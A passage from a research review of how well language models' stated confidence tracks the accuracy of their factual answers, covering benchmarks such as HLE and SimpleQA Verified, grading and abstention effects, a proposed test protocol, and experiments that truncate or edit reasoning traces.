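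HLE used a strict version of this filter. A question with a free-form answer qualified only if every screening model got it wrong. The screening models included GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, which later had calibration errors of 83 to 89%. The filter can't fully explain these errors, because Grok 2 and o3-mini, which were not used for screening, had errors of 87% and 80%. But questions that mislead one model often mislead others that learned from similar text, so the filter may have raised the unscreened models' errors too. SimpleQA's filter was milder, requiring at least one wrong answer out of four.

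### Which sets are still hard without search

In late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which dropped questions that had become too easy. Its index of 67 is the 79% of questions it answers correctly minus the 12% it answers incorrectly. It therefore gives a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it doesn't get right, even though the prompt invites it to decline. Its score may include answers from another model. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the earlier Claude Fable 5 fell back to Claude Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis' general index. In a confidence study, such a fallback would mix two models' confidence markers.

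In Haas and colleagues' September 2025 results for SimpleQA Verified, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest accuracy without tools, at 55.3%. The best current models probably do much better. The best accuracy on AA-Omniscience has roughly doubled since the benchmark launched in November 2025, even though easy questions were removed. Anthropic reported 74.2% on HLE for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, but the model used tools, so this figure doesn't show how hard the questions are to answer from memory.

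AA-Omniscience therefore has the clearest current evidence that it is hard for models without search. Even on this set, the best model makes few enough errors that a study of that model needs many questions. The older sets still suit smaller models.

When models can search, a confidence marker mostly reflects whether the model found a good source and read it correctly. Haas and colleagues report near-perfect scores on SimpleQA Verified when models can use tools, which leaves too few wrong answers to estimate AUROC well.

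### Wording and scale

The strongest example of a prompt changing calibration comes from Scale AI, which helped create HLE. In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) investigated why these two reasoning models had much lower calibration errors on HLE than earlier ones. For comparison, they replaced each model's stated confidence with a random number from 0 to 100 and recalculated the error.

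| Model on HLE | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Calibration error | Error with random confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 83% | 45% |
| o3-mini | 13.4% | 96% | 80% | 42% |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 57% | 39% |
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 34% | 36% |

o3 looks far better calibrated than o1, but its stated confidences were not significantly better than random numbers. They were spread almost evenly over the scale, and accuracy had no clear relation to confidence across bins. In every row, the calibration error is within three points of mean confidence minus accuracy. The improvement therefore came mainly from lower stated confidences, and there is little sign that they distinguished o3's right answers from its wrong ones.

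The researchers then tried GSM8k, a set of simple arithmetic word problems. o3 was right 96.7% of the time, but its average stated confidence was only 84%, and its calibration error was 24%. When they changed the prompt to ask for an explanation of the confidence score as well as the answer, o3's error fell to 9% with no real change in accuracy. o3 didn't write the explanation, but it stopped giving scores in the lower half of the scale. The new prompt didn't affect the other three models' calibration errors.

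This experiment used arithmetic questions, so it doesn't show how much the new wording would change markers on factual questions. If the wording also removed o3's low confidence scores on HLE, it would probably make calibration worse there, because most of the answers are wrong. A prompt that improves calibration on an easy set may do so only by raising confidence. Yoon and colleagues compared phrases with freely chosen numbers on trivia and found that changing the scale can matter as much as changing the wording.

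### Position, turns and answer options

A reasoning model may reach an answer in its trace before it writes its final reply, so asking it to put the marker before the answer doesn't guarantee a forecast based on the question alone. To get one, researchers need to ask for the forecast in a separate conversation and prevent the model from working out the answer first.

Researchers can also ask for confidence in a second turn, after the model has answered, so that the request doesn't influence the answer. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) did this in a comparison of fourteen models. But some software may discard the reasoning trace between turns, so the model would rate its answer without the reasoning behind it. The follow-up question may also suggest to the model that something is wrong. For a study of markers at the end of reasoning, asking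 in the same turn is the better default, and asking in a second turn is a useful comparison.

Multiple-choice questions give the model information that free-answer questions do not. In the botanist example, a model with only a vague memory of the 1870s could pick 1871 from a list whose other dates all fall after 1900. Even a blind guess among five options has a 20% chance of being right, compared with almost none for a blind guess at a year. The options can also influence the marker directly, as Yoon and colleagues found. HLE is 24% multiple choice, and some contributors wrote options so that the right one was only the most plausible of those offered. Markers on multiple-choice questions express confidence in a choice among alternatives, and studies should report them separately from markers on free answers.

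### Errors in grading

Wei and colleagues had a third annotator answer 1,000 SimpleQA questions and, after checking the disagreements, estimated that about 3% of the benchmark's questions or reference answers are faulty. These faults could explain at most about 3 of every 45 apparent errors when measured accuracy is 55%, but as many as 3 of every 10 when it is 90%. Many of these false errors will carry high confidence because the model's answer is correct, so they lower AUROC more as models improve.

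The problem may be larger in HLE. Phan and colleagues estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers, and with about 18% in a sample from biology, chemistry and health. Disagreement doesn't prove an answer wrong, and the rate depends on how disagreement is counted. If one dissenting reviewer were enough, the 18% would rise to 25%. But for a model that scores 74%, disputed questions could in principle account for over half of the apparent errors. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a revised version of the set, measures how flawed questions bias both accuracy and calibration.

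The grader's rules also affect the score. SimpleQA's original grading prompt counts a reply as incorrect if it lists several possible answers without choosing one. In their revised prompt, Haas and colleagues count almost the same reply as not attempted, which would exclude it from any score that covers only attempted questions. They also accept a range of answers to numerical questions, such as 8,199 to 8,365 for a reference answer of 8,282. This change alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1-score, which combines its accuracy on all questions with its accuracy on those it attempted, from 56.5% to 58.4% on the same 1,073 questions.

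Benchmarks also need a rule for replies that omit the confidence marker. HLE's instructions tell the judge, a language model, to record a confidence of 100 for these replies. Suppose a model is right 10% of the time and states 10% confidence, but omits the marker in a randomly chosen fifth of its replies. Under this rule, its ECE would be 0.18 and its RMS calibration error 0.40, entirely because of the missing markers. The judge also has no category for declining to answer, so the instructions, taken literally, count "I don't know" without a number as a wrong answer given with 100% confidence.

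### When a model declines to answer

If a study scores only the questions a model attempts, a model that declines to answer some questions changes which ones it is scored on. Two hypothetical models have the same knowledge and would give the same answers, with the same stated confidence, to 100 questions. On 30 familiar questions, they would state 90% confidence and get 27 right. On 70 obscure ones, they would state 60% and get only 7 right. One model answers everything, and the other says "I don't know" to all the obscure questions.

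| Model | Attempted | Accuracy on attempted questions | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 100 | 34% | 0.35 | 0.265 | 0.874 |
| Declines the obscure questions | 30 | 90% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.5 |

The cautious model seems perfectly calibrated because it declines to answer the questions on which it would be overconfident. Its AUROC falls to chance because its remaining answers all carry the same marker. Neither difference between the two models reflects how their markers relate to the truth. The cautious model is more useful to someone who wants few errors, but a study should report this as a result about when the model declines.

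On SimpleQA Verified, Claude Opus 4 attempted only 35.5% of the questions, while Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted 98.9%. Their accuracies on attempted questions were similar, at 54.1% and 55.9%, but their accuracies over the whole set were 19.2% and 55.3%. Calibration scores on attempted questions would therefore cover largely different sets of questions for the two models.

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) deal with this by asking each question twice. The model may decline the first time, but the researchers then ask for its best guess and a confidence. On PopQA, a set of questions that emphasizes little-known facts, an instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain cut the share of questions GPT-5 mini answered from 97% to 29% and raised its accuracy on the questions it answered from 47% to 78%. Its best guesses showed that it had declined 88% of the questions it would have got wrong,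 but also 53% of those it would have got right. A small Llama model given the same instruction declined almost every question, leaving too few answers to draw any conclusion about its confidence.

Forced guesses aren't a perfect substitute for ordinary answers, because the model gives them after it has already expressed doubt. Zong and colleagues also found that asking for confidence made indiscriminate refusals less common, so asking can change which questions a model attempts.

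A confidence score attached to a refusal is ambiguous. In "I don't know. Confidence: 95%", the model may be 95% sure that it doesn't know, which differs from being 95% confident in an answer. Averaging that number with confidence scores for actual answers would count a sensible refusal as extreme overconfidence. Recording it as 5% would mean guessing what the model meant, and there would still be no answer for the score to refer to.

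Penalties for wrong answers avoid some of these problems because they cover every question. But they score the decision to answer, and a good score doesn't establish that the model's stated confidence is calibrated. Conversely, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that a model that is always wrong and always states 0% has no calibration error. A study needs to report separate results for stated confidence and for declining to answer.

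### A protocol for testing prompted markers

Another team could use the following procedure to test markers on recall with these problems under control. The numbers are reasonable starting points and have no special theoretical basis.

1. Choose a recall set with free answers, such as SimpleQA Verified or the public part of AA-Omniscience. Try 100 questions first. If the model gets fewer than 20% or more than 80% right, look for a better-matched set, or use more questions so that both right and wrong answers are numerous. Do not select questions by whether the tested model got them wrong. Fix the final set before looking at any confidence scores, and leave the trial questions out of it.

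2. Turn off search and other tools. Record the exact model version and reasoning setting, and check whether a fallback model answered any of the questions. Start a new conversation for each question. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, found that runs of right or wrong answers within one query can reinforce themselves.

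3. Use one main prompt that requires an answer: "Answer from memory. Give your single best answer, even if you are unsure. On the next line, give the probability from 0 to 100 that this answer is correct." This places the marker after the reasoning and the answer, in the same turn, and makes clear which claim the number refers to.

4. Run the same questions with at least two variations, one with different wording and one with probability phrases in place of numbers. If resources allow, add a version that asks for the marker in a second turn, and record whether the trace is still available to the model. Compare the versions with a paired bootstrap. Report all of them, since choosing the best-calibrated prompt afterwards would make the model look better than it is.

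5. Test declining in a separate run. Allow "I don't know", then ask for a best guess and its confidence whenever the model uses it. Report how many questions the model declined, what share of its wrong guesses it had first declined, and what share of its right answers it gave without being forced. Keep any number attached to the refusal itself out of the calibration scores.

6. Remove the reasoning trace and the marker before grading, so that a confident tone can't sway the grader. Check at least 100 grades by hand. Check the reference answers for every wrong answer marked 90% or higher, and for an equal number of right answers with similar markers. Checking only the confident errors would correct mistakes that hurt the model and leave those that helped it.

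7. Count missing and unreadable markers, and never replace them with 100. Compute the main scores without them, then again with every missing marker set to 0 and with every one set to 100. If the conclusion changes, the model's failure to follow the format is too common to ignore.

8. Publish the prompts, the grader's instructions and a file with one row per question, giving the answer, the marker, the grade and whether the model declined in the separate run. Report accuracy, ECE, the Brier score and AUROC with intervals, plus the counts at each confidence value.

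## What benchmark comparisons of released models show

Two 2025 studies comparing reasoning models with instruct models reached nearly opposite conclusions. Zeng and colleagues found that on short factual questions, the stated confidence of small reasoning models was no better calibrated than that of instruct models, and sometimes worse. Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning models were better calibrated in almost every case, including on recall questions. Both studies compared R1-Distill-Qwen-32B with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, so much of the disagreement must come from the questions and how the researchers asked them.

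### The same questions at three stages of training

Zeng and colleagues chose their models to separate the stages of training. At 14 and 32 billion parameters, the instruct models and the R1-Distill models were trained from the same Qwen2.5 base models. DeepCoder-14B and Skywork-32B are R1-Distill models trained further with outcome-based reinforcement learning, on coding and mathematics respectively. The researchers also compared two much larger models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, although R1 is not a continuation of V3. The prompt asked for reasoning, a "best guess" and a confidence from 0% to 100%, and included a sample reply with 80% confidence. For the factual questions, the researchers calculated calibration from attempted answers only.

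| Model | Training | SimpleQA ECE | SimpleQA AUROC | AIME ECE | AIME AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruct | 0.625 | 0.622 | 0.760 | 0.670 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Imitation of traces | 0.719 | 0.613 | 0.342 | 0.847 |
| DeepCoder-14B | Reinforcement learning added | 0.705 | 0.632 | 0.222 | 0.873 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Instruct | 0.623 | 0.615 | 0.752 | 0.695 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Imitation of traces | 0.702 | 0.611 | 0.240 | 0.813 |
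| Skywork-32B | Reinforcement learning added | 0.624 | 0.615 | 0.183 | 0.928 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Instruct | 0.515 | 0.695 | 0.570 | 0.798 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning model | 0.324 | 0.705 | 0.136 | 0.942 |

On SimpleQA, training models to imitate reasoning traces made calibration worse at both sizes. At 32B, reinforcement learning then brought ECE back to the instruct model's level. AUROC hardly changed at any stage. Each of the six smaller models answered only about 230 to 315 questions correctly, so chance alone could shift its AUROC by 0.03 or 0.04, which is more than the AUROC differences among these models.

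The recovery at 32B came from lower stated confidence. These models are overconfident throughout, so their mean confidence is roughly their accuracy plus their ECE. By that estimate, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B averaged about 78% confidence and Skywork-32B about 69%, while both were right about 7% of the time. Reinforcement learning made the confidence markers less exaggerated but no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The reduction was small at 14B, where mean confidence fell only from about 78% to 76%.

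The DeepSeek models show the same pattern, but larger. ECE fell by 0.191 between V3 and R1, while AUROC rose by only 0.010, which is well within what chance could produce. Between six and nine percentage points of the drop in ECE come from R1's higher accuracy, depending on how many SimpleQA questions V3 declined, and the rest comes from lower stated confidence. R1's markers would mislead a reader less than V3's, but they would be hardly any more useful for deciding which answers to check.

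On the AIME mathematics questions, the same training greatly improved both ECE and AUROC. ECE fell partly because accuracy rose, but AUROC rose too, from 0.695 to 0.928 across the three 32B models. The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table, because the set had only 60 questions, which each model answered five times, and the 32B instruct model got about 29 of its 300 attempts right. Still, AUROC rose at every step in all three families, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

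Another of the study's scores often fell on reasoning questions after imitation training. It measures how well low confidence singles out wrong answers, using the area under a precision-recall curve. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the remaining errors had become harder to separate by confidence. But the score expected by chance equals the share of answers that are wrong, and that share also fell. On AIME at 32B, the score fell from 0.959 to 0.753 while the share of wrong answers fell from 90% to 34%, so the markers had become much better at identifying errors relative to chance.

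Results on FreshQA, a factual set that includes questions with false premises, fell between these extremes. The models answered 32 to 54% of its questions correctly. At 32B, AUROC rose from 0.732 for the instruct model to 0.769 after imitation training and 0.789 after reinforcement learning, while ECE rose from 0.438 to 0.483 and then fell to 0.442. The reasoning models' confidence therefore separated correct from incorrect answers somewhat better, but it was no better calibrated. At 14B the gain in AUROC was smaller, and reinforcement learning reversed part of it.

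On science questions, longer traces tended to come with lower accuracy and lower stated confidence, most clearly in DeepSeek-R1. Hard questions tend to produce long traces, so this correlation does not establish that reasoning for longer lowers a model's stated confidence.

### The decline of "I don't know"

Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 questions in SimpleQA and FreshQA unanswered, about half of the total, while the reasoning models R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and Skywork-32B left 76 and 63. At 14B the number fell from 1,136 to about 100, and between the DeepSeek models it fell from 480 to 81. The drop also occurred when instruct models were trained to imitate reasoning traces. OpenThinker2-32B and R1-Distill-Llama-70B, both trained this way, left only 43 and 78 questions unanswered, compared with 1,107 for the 70B instruct model.

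Zeng and colleagues take this as a sign that small reasoning models have become less aware of the limits of their knowledge. But they instructed the models to give a best guess, so a model that always answered may just have followed the instruction more closely than one that declined.

The refusals did carry information, however. The researchers divided the questions into those the instruct model had answered and those it had declined, and scored the reasoning models separately on each group. Adding accuracy to ECE again gives a rough mean confidence:

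| Reasoning model | Accuracy, instruct model answered | Confidence, instruct model answered | Accuracy, instruct model declined | Confidence, instruct model declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 10.5% | 80% | 2.4% | 74% |
| DeepCoder-14B | 10.0% | 78% | 2.8% | 72% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 17.5% | 81% | 3.7% | 75% |
| Skywork-32B | 17.1% | 77% | 3.2% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 34.6% | 66% | 11.4% | 48% |

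The reasoning models could not answer most of the questions that their instruct counterparts had declined. On the declined questions, the four smaller reasoning models lowered their stated confidence by only six to nine points, still averaging around 70% while answering about 3% correctly. DeepSeek-R1 lowered its confidence by 18 points. Part of each difference may come from the mix of sources, since the declined questions probably include more from SimpleQA and fewer from the easier FreshQA.

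These refusals also affect the AUROC comparison. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's 0.615 on SimpleQA excludes many questions that it refused and would have answered wrongly. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's 0.611 includes nearly all of those questions, which should have been the easiest errors to mark with low confidence. The reasoning model's markers may therefore be less informative than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's when both are scored on the same questions.

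### Reasoning models ahead in most comparisons

Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with instruct models from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. They used 1,000 questions from each of six sets. Two of these test recall, TriviaQA with trivia questions and NonambigQA with unambiguous general-knowledge questions. The other four are multiple-choice and need more reasoning. In the abstract of the version published at the NeurIPS conference, they report that the reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons.

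That count matches the tables for the Brier score and AUROC, but it should be 32 for all three scores, because R1-Distill-Qwen-32B also had a slightly worse ECE than its instruct counterpart on one set of mathematics questions (0.105 against 0.094). More seriously, the preprint lists identical results for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 Thinking, on every set. Two different models would not agree to three decimal places on 24 figures, so at least one row must be wrong. The other reasoning models did better on both the Brier score and AUROC in 21 of 24 comparisons, which still supports the main finding.

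On both recall sets, all four remaining reasoning models had better ECE, Brier scores and AUROC than their instruct counterparts. Higher accuracy can't explain this, because GLM-Z1 had a lower ECE and a higher AUROC than GLM-4 on NonambigQA despite answering fewer questions correctly (57.0% against 64.0%). On TriviaQA, more than 80% of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's answers fell in the two highest confidence bands. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's answers were spread over more bands, though few fell below the 50–60% band, and its confidence closely matched its accuracy above 60%.

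These results come from phrases with probability ranges. The researchers repeated the test with freely chosen numbers, which is closer to what Zeng and colleagues did. Each cell below gives the instruct model's score on NonambigQA first and the reasoning model's second:

| Models | ECE, phrases with ranges | AUROC, phrases with ranges | ECE, free numbers | AUROC, free numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
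| Qwen2.5-32B, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.297, 0.195 | 0.720, 0.749 | 0.374, 0.380 | 0.672, 0.770 |
| GLM-4, GLM-Z1 | 0.246, 0.209 | 0.643, 0.721 | 0.217, 0.306 | 0.702, 0.784 |
| EXAONE-3.5, EXAONE-Deep | 0.302, 0.288 | 0.721, 0.743 | 0.357, 0.330 | 0.647, 0.796 |

With free numbers, the reasoning models lost their advantage in ECE in two of these three families, but their advantage in AUROC grew in all three. Their markers became more exaggerated but separated right answers from wrong ones better than the instruct models' did.

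Qwen3 is a useful check because the same weights can run with thinking on or off. The doubtful row does not affect the tests with other confidence formats. When Qwen3 stated its confidence on NonambigQA in phrases alone, turning thinking on lowered its ECE from 0.370 to 0.246 and raised its AUROC from 0.600 to 0.710. With free numbers, its ECE stayed at 0.38 while its AUROC rose from 0.659 to 0.725. A trace can therefore improve discrimination on recall questions of medium difficulty even when it does not improve calibration.

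Instruct models generally still scored worse than reasoning models when given more elaborate prompts. In one such prompt, the model listed four possible answers with a confidence for each, and in another, it assessed its confidence after each of four reasoning steps. EXAONE-3.5 was a partial exception. It had a higher AUROC than EXAONE-Deep on TriviaQA with the first prompt (0.771 against 0.763) and a lower ECE on NonambigQA with the second (0.269 against 0.288).

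### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies disagree much less about ECE when both have models state their confidence as a number. In Yoon and colleagues' test, where models chose their own percentages, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and its instruct counterpart had almost the same ECE. In the other study, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had somewhat worse ECE than its counterpart on both factual sets. Neither result suggests that training a model to imitate reasoning traces improves its calibration when it has to choose its own percentage for a recalled fact.

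The way confidence is requested also affects calibration in large models. Zeng and colleagues had models answer first, then reflect on the question and their solution in a second turn before giving a confidence. On SimpleQA, this raised DeepSeek-R1's ECE from 0.324 to 0.551, while V3's fell slightly, from 0.515 to 0.500. R1 was therefore worse calibrated than V3 under this prompt, although the paper describes large reasoning models as consistently better calibrated across prompts. R1's good result on hard recall depends on giving its confidence in the same turn as the answer.

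The AUROC results need a different explanation, because Yoon and colleagues found an even larger advantage for reasoning models with free numbers. The most likely explanation is question difficulty. The models they tested answered roughly half of NonambigQA correctly, while the small models in the other study answered only 5 to 7% of SimpleQA correctly. Those few right answers probably include lucky guesses and half-remembered facts, which would be hard to distinguish from errors through reasoning. Results on FreshQA support this explanation. The 32B models answered more than a third of its questions correctly, and Zeng and colleagues found a higher AUROC for the reasoning models there too.

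Randomness in the replies may account for some of the remaining difference. Yoon and colleagues normally had each model choose its most probable next word. When they sampled words at a temperature of 0.6, as Zeng and colleagues did, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's AUROC on NonambigQA fell from 0.749 to 0.716, slightly below the instruct model's 0.720 without sampling. The reasoning model's ECE was still much better, at 0.194 against 0.297. For this pair of models, an ordinary change of settings was enough to remove the advantage in discrimination, at least with confidence phrases.

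Abstention does not fully explain the differences in calibration between models. Yoon and colleagues re-prompted models that had not given both an answer and a confidence in the required form, so refusals had little chance to remove hard questions from the scores. Refusals removed many hard questions in the other study, but on the questions that both kinds of model attempted, imitation-trained models still had a higher ECE than instruct models (0.692 against 0.598 at 14B, and 0.640 against 0.591 at 32B). The instruct models' lower ECE therefore did not come only from skipping the hardest questions.

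Yoon and colleagues forced three of the reasoning models to assess themselves, but this probably explains little, since the researchers' edits to the traces suggest that it had only a minor effect.

The studies agree that reasoning helps larger models more. On NonambigQA, the reasoning models' advantage in Brier score grew with the number of parameters, and on SimpleQA the only large improvement in ECE was DeepSeek-R1's. A larger model probably knows more of the answers, so its reasoning can draw on more knowledge. Results from 14B and 32B models may therefore underestimate the benefit for the largest current models.

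### Models from 2026

The broadest recent comparison leaves out reasoning traces. In August 2026, Şenol and colleagues gave fourteen models 3,000 questions from four categories: invented people and places, events after the models' training data ended, obscure facts, and documents with the requested value blacked out. They rejected any reply for which the provider reported reasoning tokens, which excluded newer Gemini models, whose reasoning can't be turned off. They also left out GPT-5.5 because it did not return replies reliably.

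The researchers calculated ECE only for answers without a hedge. Their published scores also imply how often each model gave such an answer and how often it was right:

| Model | Unhedged answers | Accuracy of those answers | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 26% | 39% | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 72% | 12% | 0.37 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 18% | 29% | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 43% | 24% | 0.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63% | 14% | 0.64 |
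| Gemma 4 31B | 43% | 9% | 0.74 |

Claude 5 Sonnet has by far the lowest ECE, though it may not have stated the lowest confidence. If the models were overconfident at every level, Claude 5 Sonnet's stated confidence averaged about 53% and GPT-5.4-mini's about 49%. Claude 5 Sonnet's advantage over GPT-5.4-mini would then come from declining more questions and being right more often on the rest. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged about 78% by the same calculation, so Claude 5 Sonnet's lower confidence explains much of the difference in ECE between those two.

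Across the fourteen models, how often a model hedged or declined to answer did not reliably predict its calibration. The correlation was 0.33, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.67, so a moderate relationship remains possible. Claude 4.5 Haiku hedged or declined most often, on 86% of the questions, but was badly overconfident on the rest, with an ECE of 0.42.

The study also tested what confidence models report after declining to answer, when the instructions told them to report 0. Depending on the model, they did so after 7 to 80% of their refusals. When they did not, eleven of the fourteen models mostly reported complete confidence, and two Claude models often gave values such as 95 or 98%. An earlier version of the scoring included the confidence values reported after refusals. Removing them changed the models' calibration scores by as much as 0.225, which confirms that they can distort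 a comparison.

The ECE figures are weak evidence about discrimination, which is whether models state higher confidence when they are right than when they are wrong. In two of the four categories no substantive answer could be right, so calibration error there is the average confidence in a false answer. People also checked a sample of the automatic labels, and 23% of the replies they judged to be refusals or hedges had been counted as plain answers in the calibration set. These errors probably don't explain the large differences in the table, but they may explain the smaller ones.

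For models that do reason, Scale AI's February 2026 results on Humanity's Last Exam, the benchmark from Phan and colleagues, include some more recent calibration figures:

| Model | Accuracy | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with thinking | 34.4% | 46% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% |

These errors are much lower than the 73 to 89% that Phan and colleagues reported for the first eight models. For the earlier OpenAI models that Scale AI examined, calibration error nearly equaled mean confidence minus accuracy. If the same holds here, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview still stated about 95% confidence on average, slightly more than o1, and its calibration error fell because it got more questions right. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Pro would have averaged about 80%, which would mean they had become more cautious as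 well as more accurate. All three had higher calibration errors than o3, at 34%, but o3's confidences were no better than random numbers at separating right answers from wrong ones, and the table doesn't measure that ability.

These figures predate GPT-6 and the Claude 5 models. Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of, though such an answer can still be right. Anthropic also reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declines closed-book factual questions less often than Mythos 5, giving more right answers and more wrong ones, for a slightly lower net score. Neither finding measures how well the confidence a model states on request separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

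Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, found that stated confidence was a better indicator of which of six models had produced an answer than of whether the answer was correct. However, the task was to match three short texts to their authors' ages and did not test factual recall.

### Differences the comparisons cannot isolate

Released models differ in more than the training a study sets out to compare. An instruct model and an R1-Distill model may share a base, but their developers trained them on different examples, and the instruct model also went through reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful replies. Any of these choices could explain a difference in their markers. Comparing Skywork-32B with R1-Distill-Qwen-32B is cleaner because Skywork-32B was trained from the R1-Distill model. That additional training was reinforcement learning on mathematics, though,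 and rewarding correct answers to factual questions might affect the markers differently. Qwen3's two modes share the same weights, but its developers trained it to behave differently in each.

Grading errors are another concern when accuracy is very low. Zeng and colleagues used a language model to grade the SimpleQA answers and did not check its grades by hand. If a model's measured accuracy is 7% and the grader accepted 1% of its wrong answers, about one in eight of the answers marked correct is actually wrong. Random mistakes of this kind pull AUROC toward 0.5 and could hide a modest difference between models.

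The models also gave all these markers in response to direct requests. The sample reply in Zeng and colleagues' prompt used 80%, and the smaller reasoning models' stated confidence averaged between 69 and 78% on SimpleQA, so the example may have influenced the numbers. A model that adds markers unprompted might do so mainly when it recognizes a fact, or mainly when it is uncertain. Those markers would cover a different set of answers and could be more or less accurate than these benchmarks suggest.

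## Experiments that shorten, extend or edit the reasoning

Several research teams have tested whether the reasoning itself makes a confidence marker more accurate by changing the reasoning trace while keeping the model and questions the same. Most of their recall questions were of medium difficulty, meaning that a model with about 32 billion parameters got half to three-quarters of them right. Much less of the evidence comes from questions as hard as SimpleQA's.

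### Cutting the trace short

Yoon and colleagues collected complete traces from four reasoning models and their instruct counterparts. They then gave each model the question again with the first 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the tokens (words and word fragments) in its own trace. At each cutoff, they added text that ended the reasoning and recorded the model's answer and stated confidence.

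Stated confidence can change substantially within one trace even when the answer stays the same. On the question about the Athenian council of 500, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B answered Cleisthenes at every point where the trace was cut. Its stated confidence rose after the model identified Cleisthenes as the council's creator, fell when the model considered Pericles, and rose again after it ruled him out.

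To look for a trend, the researchers calculated ECE, the Brier score and AUROC at each of the eleven cuts and fitted a straight line to each score. On both recall sets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, nearly all the lines for reasoning models sloped towards better scores. For EXAONE-Deep on NonambigQA, the fitted line for ECE fell by about 0.16 and the line for AUROC rose by about 0.24 between the start of the trace and the end, while accuracy rose by only about two percentage points. The instruct models mostly showed no reliable trend, and where they did show one, calibration got worse.

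However, GLM-Z1's accuracy on TriviaQA rose by about nine percentage points, which probably explains part of its fall in ECE. The significance tests also treat the eleven data points as independent, although each segment contains all the earlier ones, so the trends are less certain than the tests suggest.

More importantly, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B started from a low AUROC on NonambigQA: 0.618 without any trace, compared with 0.720 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The full trace raised it to 0.749, so about three-quarters of the improvement only brought the reasoning model up to the instruct model's level. The instruct models had their best Brier scores on this set with no reasoning at all. The reasoning models probably started low because training had accustomed them to writing a trace first, which made answering immediately unfamiliar. They do need the trace to state their confidence well, but it may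 give them only a little information that an instruct model lacks.

### Removing parts of the trace

Yoon and colleagues also edited R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's traces and had the model state an answer and a confidence after reading the edited version. In one version, they cut the passage in which they had forced the model to explicitly assess its own confidence. They then had GPT-4.1 make two further versions from these shortened traces. In one, it removed or rephrased hedges such as "I think" and "maybe". In the other, it deleted alternatives, corrections and backtracking, leaving only the steps that supported the final answer.

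| Trace the model received | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| No confidence passage | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| No confidence passage or hedges | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| No confidence passage, alternatives or backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No trace | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

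GPT-4.1 started from traces without the confidence passage, so the second row is the baseline for its edits. Accuracy on NonambigQA stayed between 49.1% and 50.0% in all four versions with a trace, so the edits changed the markers much more than the answers. Adding ECE to accuracy again gives a rough mean confidence of about 68% in the baseline, 76% without hedges, and 84% without alternatives and backtracking. Deleting the alternatives and backtracking raised stated confidence by about 16 points, with almost no gain in accuracy.

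Discrimination changed differently. Compared with the fair baseline, removing alternatives and backtracking raised AUROC slightly on NonambigQA, from 0.718 to 0.728. It lowered AUROC on TriviaQA, from 0.763 to 0.734, but with 1,000 questions a change of that size could be due to chance. Yoon and colleagues report that the removal made all the scores worse, which is true in comparison with the complete trace.

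Removing the hedges clearly raised AUROC on both datasets. On TriviaQA, the model then almost always stated either 95% or 65%, and its answers were mostly right at 95% and mostly wrong at 65%. Yoon and colleagues attribute the higher AUROC to the model using only two levels. But merging levels normally lowers AUROC, so the model probably separated right answers from wrong ones better after the edit. The hedges had probably lowered its confidence in many right answers as well as wrong ones, which brought its average confidence closer to its accuracy but made right and wrong answers harder to tell apart by confidence.

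### What edits by another model can prove

These experiments establish that stated confidence depends on the text of the trace, since changing the text changed the confidence while the model's weights and the questions stayed the same. It is harder to say which feature of the text was responsible, because each edit changed several things at once.

Deleting the alternatives from a reasoning trace also shortens it, which may partly explain why confidence rose. In a published example about the Order of the Elephant, GPT-4.1 cut a trace from about 250 words to about 60 when it deleted the alternatives. To separate the two effects, researchers could cut the same number of words from each trace while keeping the alternatives.

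The hedge edits also changed the meaning. In the original trace, the model wrote that it did not recall any Swedish or Norwegian order named after an elephant. GPT-4.1 changed this to a factual claim that no such orders exist, which rules out two alternatives.

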